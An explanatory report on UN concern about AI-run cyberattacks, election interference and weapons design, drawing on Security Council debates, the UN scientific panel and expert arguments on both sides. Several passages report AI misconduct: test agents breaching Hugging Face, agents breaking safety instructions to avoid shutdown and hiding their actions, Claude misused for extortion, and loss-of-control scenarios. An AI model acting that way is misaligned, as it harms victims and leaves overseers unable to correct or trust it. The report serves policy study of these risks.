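# AI-run cyberattacks, election interference and weapons design: the threat scenarios behind UN concern

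## What UN bodies fear, and what "without a human in the loop" means

The United Nations Security Council first discussed artificial intelligence (AI) in July 2023. Since then, UN officials and a UN scientific panel have repeatedly raised three dangers: AI systems that attack computer networks, sway elections, or help people create weapons, especially biological and chemical ones. People have done all of this without AI. The newer worry is the AI agent, a system that plans and acts towards a goal using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or other agents. An agent can take many steps between human instructions, and "without a human in the loop" describes a harmful operation in which no person approves those steps.

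"Without a human in the loop" can describe a criminal who starts an attack and leaves it to run, a company's own agent that does damage nobody asked for, or a drone that picks whom to kill. These cases call for different evidence and remedies. Governments also disagree about the remedies, with some pressing for common international rules and others for national capability and better defences.

### The Security Council record

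The United Kingdom convened the July 2023 meeting. According to the United Nations news report, Secretary-General António Guterres warned of very serious consequences for peace if AI became primarily a weapon for launching cyberattacks, generating deepfakes (fabricated audio, images or video of real people) or spreading disinformation. Cyberattacks were thus a named concern from the start, and elections came up in a remark about social media, whose platforms "are now used to undermine elections". Weapons design received less attention. Guterres listed biotechnology with nuclear weapons, neurotechnology and robotics among the fields whose interaction with AI he found "deeply alarming".

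The Council took up AI again on 19 December 2024. The US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, was due to chair, according to Security Council Report, which tracks the Council's work. Guterres spoke of deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation that can manipulate public opinion, trigger crises and erode trust, according to UN Geneva's *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council*. That account mentions misuse in digital security only in passing. On weapons, it covers AI that selects targets and the possible link between AI and nuclear arms, but not AI that designs weapons. His most general statement on autonomy, in the official United Nations record of the meeting, was that AI "without human oversight would leave the world blind".

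Guterres spoke most plainly about hacking and elections on 24 September 2025, in a Security Council debate chaired by South Korean President Lee Jae Myung. "AI-enabled cyberattacks can disrupt or destroy critical infrastructure in minutes", he said, according to the wire story Sakshi Post ran as *UN chief stresses need to ensure human control of AI*. He also asked governments, platforms, media and civil society to work together against deepfakes aimed at peace processes, humanitarian access and elections. On weapons, he repeated an older demand for a ban on arms that operate without human control, and the United Nations coverage of the debate adds that he insisted humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Mishra's UN News report, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, likewise includes his remarks on targeting and nuclear decisions but none on weapons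 design.

The Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026 and again on 24 November, in an open debate on conflict resolution and rapid technological change called by Latvia, which held the presidency. The speakers included Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and a Microsoft vice-president. The Turkish daily Yeni Şafak lists three risks from Guterres's speech: military use of AI, disinformation, and an "uncontrolled race" between companies and between states. On military use, he said that increasingly autonomous capabilities were coming within reach of armed groups as well as states, which raised concerns in cyberspace, outer space and the life sciences. On disinformation, he said, "A fabricated voice or video can derail a peace process or incite violence." *ONU* (2026), a report by the Chilean broadcaster Cooperativa, has a similar line on cyberspace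 but is mostly about weapons.

Cyberattacks and fabricated media recur in these accounts. Elections appear by name as a target of AI only in 2025, and are otherwise covered by broader phrases about public opinion. The references to weapons design are no more specific than "biotechnology" and "life sciences". Guterres nearly always discusses human control in terms of the use of force, meaning who selects a target and who launches a missile. The UN's scientists are much clearer about the possibility that a hacking operation or an influence campaign might itself run without people.

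Most of what Guterres has told the Council about weapons, then, concerns weapons that select and attack their own targets. AI is a component of such a weapon but may not have helped invent it. The UN calls these lethal autonomous weapons systems, and in 2023 Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 against those that work without human control. He and the ICRC's president renewed their appeal for binding limits in August 2026. Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that neither organisation had confirmed any use on the battlefield. Semafor's *UN Secretary-General seeks ban on AI weapons*, however, counts such weapons as already in use, citing reports that Ukraine killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024. States missed the deadline for the treaty. In Geneva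 on 21 November 2026, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and advise whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A month earlier, in a committee of the General Assembly, 163 states had called for negotiations. But the Convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed moving faster, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters.

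### The scientific panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI may not study autonomous weapons. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, by resolution 79/325, and limited it to the non-military domain. This limit also affects its work on weapons design. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) discusses chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors under the heading of evidence gaps, but places the military side of the problem outside the Panel's mandate. The Panel could therefore examine a terrorist group's use of AI to develop such weapons, but not a government's use of AI in a secret weapons programme.

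The Panel has 40 members from 37 countries, who serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Its task is to set out where scientists agree, where they disagree and what nobody yet knows. It makes no policy recommendations. At the launch on 1 July 2026, Bengio said that recommendations would politicise the work and so undermine the Panel's ability to supply evidence (United Nations, *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*). The preliminary report draws together published research, company documents and public data sets.

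Ressa told reporters that the members, appointed in February, had produced the text in about a month and a half, and that its figures run only through May 2026. It covers nothing that happened from June onwards, which is a serious limit in this field. According to a United Nations (2026) release, a first comprehensive report is due in 2027, with briefs on single topics in between.

It is slightly unclear how far the members agreed on the text. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", arguing that forty people from different contexts move towards the centre when they have to agree, so the result is the minimum they all accept. The report's own disclaimer describes only a broad consensus, in which no member need endorse every point. It seems safest to read any single sentence as one that most members could accept.

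The members' caution varies across the three scenarios. They write that AI agents are rapidly getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws and could enable continuous autonomous influence operations, but that the real extent of the biological and chemical danger remains "poorly understood".

### The scenarios as chains of steps

*Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) also covers these threats, from the security side. It reports on a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, though the views are the authors' own. Between 2022 and 2025 the project consulted more than 200 experts from universities, industry, governments and international organisations. It lists influence operations, cyberattacks and weapons development as possible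 misuses of civilian AI, which matches the UN's three fears almost exactly.

The SIPRI paper also explains why no diplomatic forum has been an obvious place to discuss the subject. The negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, a General Assembly agreement of 2024, treated military AI as out of scope, which also excluded most of the question of how someone might turn a civilian system into a weapon. Diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons look only at systems that armies develop. Neither process covers a commercial chatbot used by a criminal or a foreign intelligence service.

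Many civilian goods, such as pick-up trucks, have been used for violence, but Boulanin and his co-authors give three reasons for treating AI separately. It lowers the skill and money that some attacks require, it lets an attacker work at a much larger scale, and it may create new ways to do harm, as one experiment suggested when researchers used generative AI to design new toxic molecules. None of these reasons depends on autonomy, because a person who uses AI as a tool and makes every decision gets the same advantages. Whether an operation can run without people is a separate question, and answering it requires examining the steps in each scenario.

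| Step | Cyberattack | Election interference | Weapons design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Pick an organisation or a network | Pick an electorate or a group of voters | Pick the harm and the kind of substance or organism to cause it |
| Plan | Decide what to go after and in what order | Settle messages, false identities and timing | Work out a design and a way to make it |
| Act | Enter the network | Publish material or talk with voters | Obtain materials and do the laboratory work |
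| Adapt | Change course when a defence gets in the way | Change the message when voters ignore it | Find out why an attempt failed and try again |
| Achieve the effect | Steal data, extort money or stop a service | Change votes or turnout | Produce something that works, and use it |

An attacker can complete every step in the cyberattack column at a computer. Election interference is also digital until the last row, which depends on how voters respond, and a campaign can publish for months without influencing anyone. Weapons work becomes physical at the third row, where a person or machine has to handle materials. Strictly, "design" is only the second row of that column, but the fear concerns all five. A system that does one step very well still hasn't completed the chain, and most tests and incidents involve only some of the steps.

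The SIPRI report's political example shows that AI may perform only a small part of an operation. In the last days of Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, during the period when parties must keep silent, a fabricated recording spread online in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. He lost, though researchers still dispute whether the clip affected the result. Boulanin and colleagues say AI generated the audio, but nothing in their account suggests that it also chose the target or the timing.

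### Who decides at each step

The loop terms describe who makes the decision at a single step of an operation. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person approves. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when nobody approves the action and nobody can stop it. The Panel uses "in the loop" without defining it. Within one operation, a person may be in the loop when the victim is chosen and out of the loop an hour later.

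SIPRI cites a case that shows the mixture. In August 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had misused its model Claude for "large-scale theft and extortion of personal data". People supplied the purpose. SIPRI does not say in its summary who picked the victims, so the first step is uncertain. Claude then helped to plan the operations and carried out parts of them. It selected by itself which data to steal. That choice depends on what an attacker finds once inside, so it belongs at least partly to the "adapt" row. Claude also set the sums to demand and wrote the threatening notes. The last step, payment, was up to the victims.

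If the criminals had read and approved each list of files and each ransom figure before anything went out, they would have been in the loop, with Claude as their assistant. If they had let it run and watched its progress, ready to halt it, they would have been on the loop. If they had given the order and returned only to collect the money, the steps in between would have run without them. The published description, which uses the words "parts of" and "autonomously", fits something between these cases, and it comes from the company whose product the criminals used. It supports the claim that a model made consequential decisions during a real crime, but it does not establish that a model ran one from end to end.

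If an attack can do its damage in minutes, as Guterres said, a supervisor who checks in every hour is nominally *on* the loop but in practice *out of* it. Requiring human approval for each action can also fail, because a person who has to approve several hundred actions in an afternoon will probably stop reading them.

The phrase "human in the loop" fits cyberattacks awkwardly because it comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human is an officer whose judgement protects the person being targeted. In the extortion case, the human is the extortionist, whose presence protects victims only in that he might lose his nerve. Handing the work to an AI mostly reduces the labour and skill he needs, so he can extort more people at once without knowing how to carry out the attacks himself.

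### Misuse and unsanctioned action

This is one reason to distinguish autonomous misuse from unsanctioned action, which UN speakers tend to combine. *Autonomous misuse* is a harmful operation that a person starts and an AI system carries out without further human decisions. *Unsanctioned action* is a harmful act by an AI system that neither its developer nor its user ordered. Bengio combined the two in the statement that the United Nations issued with the preliminary report, when he said that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from AI "either on its own or due to malicious users". That is sound enough as a warning, but it covers two chains of events with different origins.

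Harm like that in the extortion case could also happen without criminals. A firm might ask an agent to check the security of the firm's own network, and the agent, in pursuit of that task, might break into a supplier's system and copy its data. The supplier's loss may be just as large, even though nobody chose it as a victim. Refusals and account checks, which stop a model from helping with harmful requests, would not have prevented this because the firm's request was harmless. The firm would have needed tighter limits on what the agent could reach, and someone or something to notice when it went beyond its task. Mixed cases are also possible, such as when a thief tells an agent to break into one system and it breaks into six.

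SIPRI's report separates the two by sorting risks by how the harm arises. Misuse is deliberate, accidental risk arises from the intended use of a system, and structural risk comes from the effects of AI's spread on economies and societies. The report counts loss of control, in which a superintelligent AI escapes human direction, as an accidental risk. In November 2025 it called that scenario "highly contested" because many people in the field found it very implausible. Eight months later, the United Nations panel wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, that evidence of violations is accumulating, and that AI systems in laboratory settings had broken safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

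The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The SIPRI statement is about a machine that outwits humanity. An unsanctioned action requires only an agent that has access to something valuable and does something it was told not to do, or something nobody thought to forbid, so a person can entirely doubt the SIPRI scenario and still expect unsanctioned actions.

The distinction also helps explain the Panel's main conclusion about agents. Institutions built around static models and human-in-the-loop software, its members write, do not fit systems that act in the world and can cause loss and harm "without an identifiable human in the loop". The word "identifiable" is important because it covers both kinds of case. With unsanctioned action, there may be no person who made the harmful decision. With autonomous misuse there is one, but that person may have given a single instruction from another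 country weeks earlier, and investigators may never connect them to the damage. Rules on liability and incident reporting generally depend on knowing who was operating the system. The Panel wants such rules to take account of attribution and of who has operational control, especially as agents begin to direct other agents. The Panel makes no recommendations, but this conclusion comes close to one. Its members cite no study for the conclusion, so it is best read as their collective judgement.

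The Panel's members discuss putting a human back in the loop as a remedy more carefully than many of the speeches do. A reviewer at the end of a workflow, or even at every step, does not automatically improve outcomes. The members would rather assign people to tasks where uncertainty is high, where context or ethical judgement matters a great deal, or where no automatic check yet exists. This still requires a way to tell whether the oversight works. According to the Panel, nobody has yet turned human oversight into a requirement that an inspector could measure and that states when a person must step in, which actions must be reversible and who answers for the result.

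## The view that the dangers are near and need common international rules

Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, told a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026 that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. He described a threat that "none can contain alone". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called AI "the most important global security issue facing the world today", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Secretary-General Guterres also wants states to act together and soon. When he launched the panel's preliminary report in July, he told governments "do not wait", according to the United Nations transcript. A year earlier, he had reminded the Council that states had agreed on rules for nuclear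 arms and aviation safety, UN News (2025) reported.

The three men want somewhat different things, but their reasoning is similar. AI is becoming more capable very quickly. Agents act with little supervision, whoever has one can run many copies, and the damage they do can cross borders. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent will obey, and there may be no conclusive proof of the danger until the harm occurs. If all that is right, governments should agree on rules before they have that proof, and one country's rules will not be enough.

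### Speed, copies and borders

The evidence for rapid progress is good, though some of it is only loosely related to the UN's fears. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, told reporters in July that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Experts wrote the test's 2,500 questions to be too hard for AI. The test measures academic knowledge, so the rise is little direct evidence of skill at hacking or laboratory work.

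At the same briefing, Bengio said he saw no evidence that AI had reached a plateau, as some researchers thought, but he accepted that companies might stop making progress the following month. Other researchers expected the exponential trend to continue. He was concerned that societies had prepared only for slow progress. The fast case includes *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, and each generation speeds up the next.

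By September Amodei thought this had begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing role in its own development. His testimony is valuable because he can see inside one of the leading companies, but that also makes it hard for outsiders to check. Ressa had pointed out that developers can watch how these systems behave in the real world, while everyone else learns only what the developers choose to share.

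Amodei's other reason for alarm was that agents OpenAI was testing had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He conceded that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that a similarly disobedient and more capable swarm might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His timeline would place the danger between March and September 2027. The swarm would use a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. For this to happen, the agents' abilities would have to grow much faster than either their obedience or other people's defences.

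The claim that these dangers cross borders is easier to support than the claim that they are near. An attacker can reach a foreign network as easily as a domestic one, and a contagious disease will spread regardless of a government's AI policy. A model built or used under lax rules could therefore harm a country with strict ones.

### What the Panel concluded from the breach

On 21 September, two days before the Council met, the Panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face breach. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" for any case in which people cannot reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI agent. Bengio said three conditions that could lead to it had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. The Panel's members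 concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents.

They offered two explanations for what had gone wrong. The default one is that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and safeguards were falling behind capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If so, a safeguard that works today may fail once agents understand it and can plan around it. This is what the Panel meant when it said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

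Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief on why better models might not solve the problem. Greater competence usually helps when a system errs because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request. But when a system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, better planning can make things worse by making the system more effective at pursuing that goal. The brief also reports that several layers of protection, including monitoring and response, failed at once. That finding is consistent with both the ordinary explanation and the grave one, and a single incident cannot show how much each contributed.

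The Panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that these systems would stay controllable. It suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as corporate governance. That is close to the case for common rules, but the Panel's mandate keeps it from recommending any. Bengio can recommend rules when he speaks for himself, and in his Council speech he called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI* (2026). His proposals are separate from the Panel's findings, although he helped to write both.

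### Which premises each scenario needs

A cyberattack carried out by an AI agent without human involvement illustrates nearly every part of this argument. The agent has to be capable and run unsupervised, and copies of it multiply the damage. If nobody ordered the attack, the main concern is that nothing guarantees an agent will obey people. If a criminal ordered it, the agent is obeying, and the concern is instead that nothing guarantees a model will refuse the wrong person.

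The weapons design scenario depends on fewer of the premises. It does not require swarms or disobedient agents, because one person with a chatbot and a laboratory might be enough if the model's refusals failed and its help was good enough. Amodei's warning to the Council was about human bioterrorists. The point about borders holds for a contagious pathogen but much less for a chemical weapon, whose effects stay mostly where someone releases it.

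Of the three threats, election interference relies most on running many copies of an AI, since a conversation with one voter changes at most one vote. Ressa said in July that generative AI repeats the methods of earlier social media disinformation, only faster, more cheaply and more personally. Bengio, in an AFP interview published by The Straits Times as *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, worried that AI agents could form individual connections with people and persuade them to act against the common interest. But a political party can run such a campaign entirely within its own country. In that case, the argument that the threat crosses borders is weak, and an international agreement would help only if it also governed what parties do at home.

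### The evidence dilemma

Governments want evidence before they restrict a technology, but AI changes faster than researchers can gather good evidence about it. The Panel's co-chairs call this the *evidence dilemma*. Bengio gave the example of studies of AI's effect on jobs, which take a year or two. By the time they appear, the systems have changed. Ressa said policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it. Governments often have to act under uncertainty, but she thought AI was a special case because some mistakes may be irreversible.

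Taken by itself, this argument is too broad. Almost any new technology has some imaginable but unproven danger, and a government that treated missing evidence as a reason to act could end up regulating against dangers that exist only in fiction. Bengio himself admits that some of his scenarios sound like science fiction. The natural reply is to restrict the argument to dangers where someone has measured a trend that leads towards the harm and nobody could undo the harm afterwards.

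That restriction is sensible but stricter than it looks. Cyberattacks best meet the condition about trends, since the Panel found that agents are rapidly getting better at exploiting software flaws. But much of the damage from hacking can be repaired, as companies restore their systems and absorb the loss. The exceptions are attacks that kill people, for instance by shutting down a hospital, and perhaps the botnet that Amodei fears, which would be hard to remove.

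Nobody can reverse the deaths in an epidemic caused by a biological weapon, but the Panel's preliminary report called the real extent of the danger "poorly understood". The case is weakest for elections. An election result usually stands, and the winning government can make lasting changes, but evidence that AI is getting better at writing or arguing does not yet show that it is changing more votes.

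So none of the three threats fully passes the test. A looser rule that accepts weaker evidence when the harm is extremely grave would include biological weapons, and people who hold this view seem to rely on something like it in practice. But part of the original objection then returns, because someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

Some of the missing evidence now exists. Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year", when researchers saw early signs of deception and cheating in frontier models. This partly vindicates the early warnings, but it doesn't show that earlier restrictions would have been wise. Amodei thinks the calls in 2023 to pause AI made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had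 little to study during a pause. He compares it to learning human psychology from bacteria. One of the main advocates of slowing down now therefore believes that waiting was right three years ago, a conclusion he could not have drawn from the evidence dilemma.

Bengio advised governments to choose policies that work whether AI progress stalls or speeds up. Incident reporting does well by that standard because it costs fairly little and produces the evidence that is missing. Slowing development is harder to justify, because if AI was going to plateau anyway, the world would have given up some benefits for nothing.

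### What they ask for

Amodei asked the Council for common standards for testing models, stronger evaluation and verification, international reporting of serious safety incidents, and agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

The tests would cover misuse and loss of control. Each company now sets its own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, and Ressa noted that no standard evaluation or outside check exists. Common tests would let governments compare models from different companies and would reduce what a company gains by testing carelessly.

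In the September press release, Panel member Qinghua Lu cited aviation as a model for incident reporting. She added that existing practices might not be enough for more autonomous agents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up an incident hotline with China.

The proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons is harder to assess. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its member states to develop such weapons by any means, but it has no inspectors, and terrorists will not feel bound by a treaty. A new agreement would probably add most by requiring governments to make companies test their models and prevent them from giving dangerous help. That would again require common standards and a decision about who verifies compliance.

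Amodei's September essay goes beyond this list. He proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He calls this "pacing". Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm it. The November essay turns the idea into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

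Guterres has focused more on institutions. RTT News and dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that, after the Panel's brief came out, he noted a call for states to explore an international body that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses capability thresholds. On the same day, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction. The United States opposes any global regulatory scheme, which seriously weakens such a plan because many of the leading AI companies are American.

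There is also disagreement about which countries to include. Amodei would start with democracies and keep the restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the rules need to reach everyone, because a pathogen designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alignment. A closed group would also struggle with verification and legitimacy. This is a serious difficulty for Amodei's plan to start with democracies, because so much of his own case rests on harm that crosses borders. He would presumably answer that a small agreement is possible sooner, and that democracies should not slow down so much that China overtakes them.

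### Whether the companies have to race

Bengio and Amodei disagree most openly about competition. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solutions, and "say they are locked in a race" to make their systems more powerful. He told the Council not to accept this, because "the race is not a law of nature" but the result of the companies' own choices.

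Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He told the Council that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, and the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. But he thinks that stopping or pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government help. He prefers a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them.

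The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He also argued that the safety practices at Anthropic's "top" are still far from adequate. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field. Amodei also has an interest in the answer, because his company is preparing to sell shares to the public and he presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage.

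Both men can be partly right. Each company chooses to compete, as Bengio says, and no company could end the competition by dropping out. Their disagreement affects how much to rely on voluntary promises. If competition forces companies to move fast, a promise to slow down may last only until a rival catches up, and binding rules become more important. If the companies have more freedom than they admit, governments can press each of them to slow down now, while diplomats are still negotiating.

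## The view that human operators and practical obstacles still decide the outcome

Bengio and Amodei both reason from how fast AI models are improving. Other researchers accept that progress is fast but doubt that it reveals much about the danger, because an attack, a campaign or a weapon also needs things that a better model does not supply. Examples are a way to turn stolen access into money, voters who pay attention, and a laboratory team with years of practice. These researchers therefore consider a model's test results a poor guide to what will happen in the world.

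### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made the general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They do not mean that AI is minor, since they put it in a class with electricity and the internet.

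Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's *capability*, or what it can do, from its *power*, or its ability to modify its environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing, but argue that a capable system can do great harm only if it also gains power, for example through access to money, accounts or machinery. They would therefore rather limit that power. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can stop such a system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means training systems not to act against human interests.

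Tests sometimes measure capability badly. The essay's best example is a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis in hospital patients. It seemed accurate in Epic's validation, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alarms. A hacking test could mislead in the same way if it gave the model a hint that no real network would provide.

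The essay's other main argument is that adoption is slow. Factories needed nearly 40 years to get much out of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that this is much less reassuring about misuse. A thief, unlike a hospital, can rely on AI without training staff or satisfying regulators. They say the question for misuse is whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same capability, known as the offence-defence balance. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan said bottlenecks would spread AI's effects, "both good and bad", over decades, which is a broader claim than his own essay allows.

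The two authors also do not rely on a human in the loop. They worry that reviewers may stop paying attention and that less careful competitors would beat anyone who insisted on approving every action. They prefer audits, monitoring, strict limits on what a system can reach, and automatic cut-offs.

### Getting into a network and getting paid

Security specialists have used superhuman tools for years. Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to find its flaws, work at a scale no person can match, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan note that fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. AI might follow the same course. They acknowledge that earlier transitions caused disruption, recalling a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. This time, they expect schools,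 hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

Several people who work in security responded skeptically to the AI news of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at an unprecedented rate. In *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat, but it doesn’t rewrite the rules*, Ahmad (2026) accepted that the model was a threat but not that it had fundamentally changed cybersecurity. The security firm TrustedSec, in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, pointed out that attackers were still making money from weaknesses that defenders had left open the previous quarter, and that criminals had once rented ready-made attack kits for very little money. The security firm Kudelski Security called the alarm over the Hugging Face breach "more hysterics than reality", while admitting that much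 about the breach was still unknown. If attackers can already get in through weaknesses that defenders have left open, an AI that finds new ones adds less than it seems to.

After breaking in, a criminal also has to find something valuable, keep access long enough to take it, and collect the money without getting caught. These steps probably prevent many attacks from making money. They don't hinder an attacker who only wants to cause damage, and an AI agent acting without human instructions doesn't need to make a profit.

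The ease of retrying weakens the defence further. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the AI during the breach, according to Fortune (2026). Most of them failed, but together they gradually opened a path. The company concluded that agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. A low test score can therefore understate the danger, the opposite of the error with the sepsis tool, because an agent that fails at nearly everything may still get in if it can keep trying. Every failure also leaves evidence, and Hugging Face said that defenders now have more of it to interpret. That helps an organisation with staff to monitor its network, but does little for a school that has none. The obstacle therefore still holds for well-defended networks, which were already harder targets.

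### Why more misinformation may not mean more influence

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, made the best-known case that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. They addressed the worries that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. They argue that demand and attention, rather than supply, limit how much misinformation people consume. People can already find more false claims than they could ever read, so additional ones will mostly go unread.

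Better quality may not help misinformation much either. Polish can make a clip look less authentic, according to the summary of the paper in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*. Generative AI also does little to improve the systems that deliver personalized messages to particular people, and most recipients ignore the messages anyway.

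The 2024 elections seemed to support this view. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI. In a Reuters Institute article, *Generative AI and elections*, they advised readers to worry more about humans than about AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at 78 election deepfakes and concluded in a December 2024 essay that political misinformation was not an AI problem. But the "yet" in Simon and Altay's title is important, because the 2024 elections tested the AI of 2024, when people mostly used it to make material that they then distributed themselves.

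Being able to retry helps an agent less in election interference than in hacking. It can publish a thousand versions of a message and see which ones people click on, but it cannot see how those people vote or rerun the election. Chatbot conversations are a more serious problem for the demand-side account, which is mainly about messages that people scroll past. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate already wants the information and is paying attention. Persuasion experiments can show whether such a conversation changes a vote.

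In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, objected that evolution gives no particular reason to think people are near the limit of ability at such tasks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on tools, including AI, as well as biology.

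Even if they are right, the prediction is only somewhat reassuring about elections. Changing a vote requires almost no immediate sacrifice, so it is a much easier request than handing over one's savings. A persuader as good as a trained canvasser, rather than a superhuman one, might be enough for a campaign if it were available to every voter at once.

### What a weapons protocol leaves out

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, has made the most detailed case that practical skill limits biological weapons. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she used the history of the American and Soviet programmes to argue that a programme can gather the right information and expertise and still fail. Much of what a programme needs is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down.

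Her article *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how Soviet scientists in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent it for production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The staff there had extensive protocols and samples, but they could not make the weapon until a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. They then needed three more years to adapt the process to their own plant and conditions. Production took five years to achieve, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. Producing a Soviet smallpox weapon also required its designers on site.

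Individuals hold some of this knowledge, occasionally without knowing it. A team may also know things that no member knows alone, and it tends to lose that knowledge when it breaks up. Organisations have work habits that help or hinder learning. Covert programmes are at a disadvantage in all these respects, because most begin with little relevant expertise and then organise themselves to avoid detection, which makes learning harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also criticises threat assessments that stop at the design of an agent, since both superpowers had agents that failed at later stages.

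A lack of tacit knowledge delayed the Stepnogorsk plant for years, but the plant eventually produced a weapon, so the history supports a slightly weaker claim than people sometimes draw from it. A small group without a visiting team of designers would presumably do much worse. Because living agents are sensitive to handling, her cases also offer less guidance on chemical weapons.

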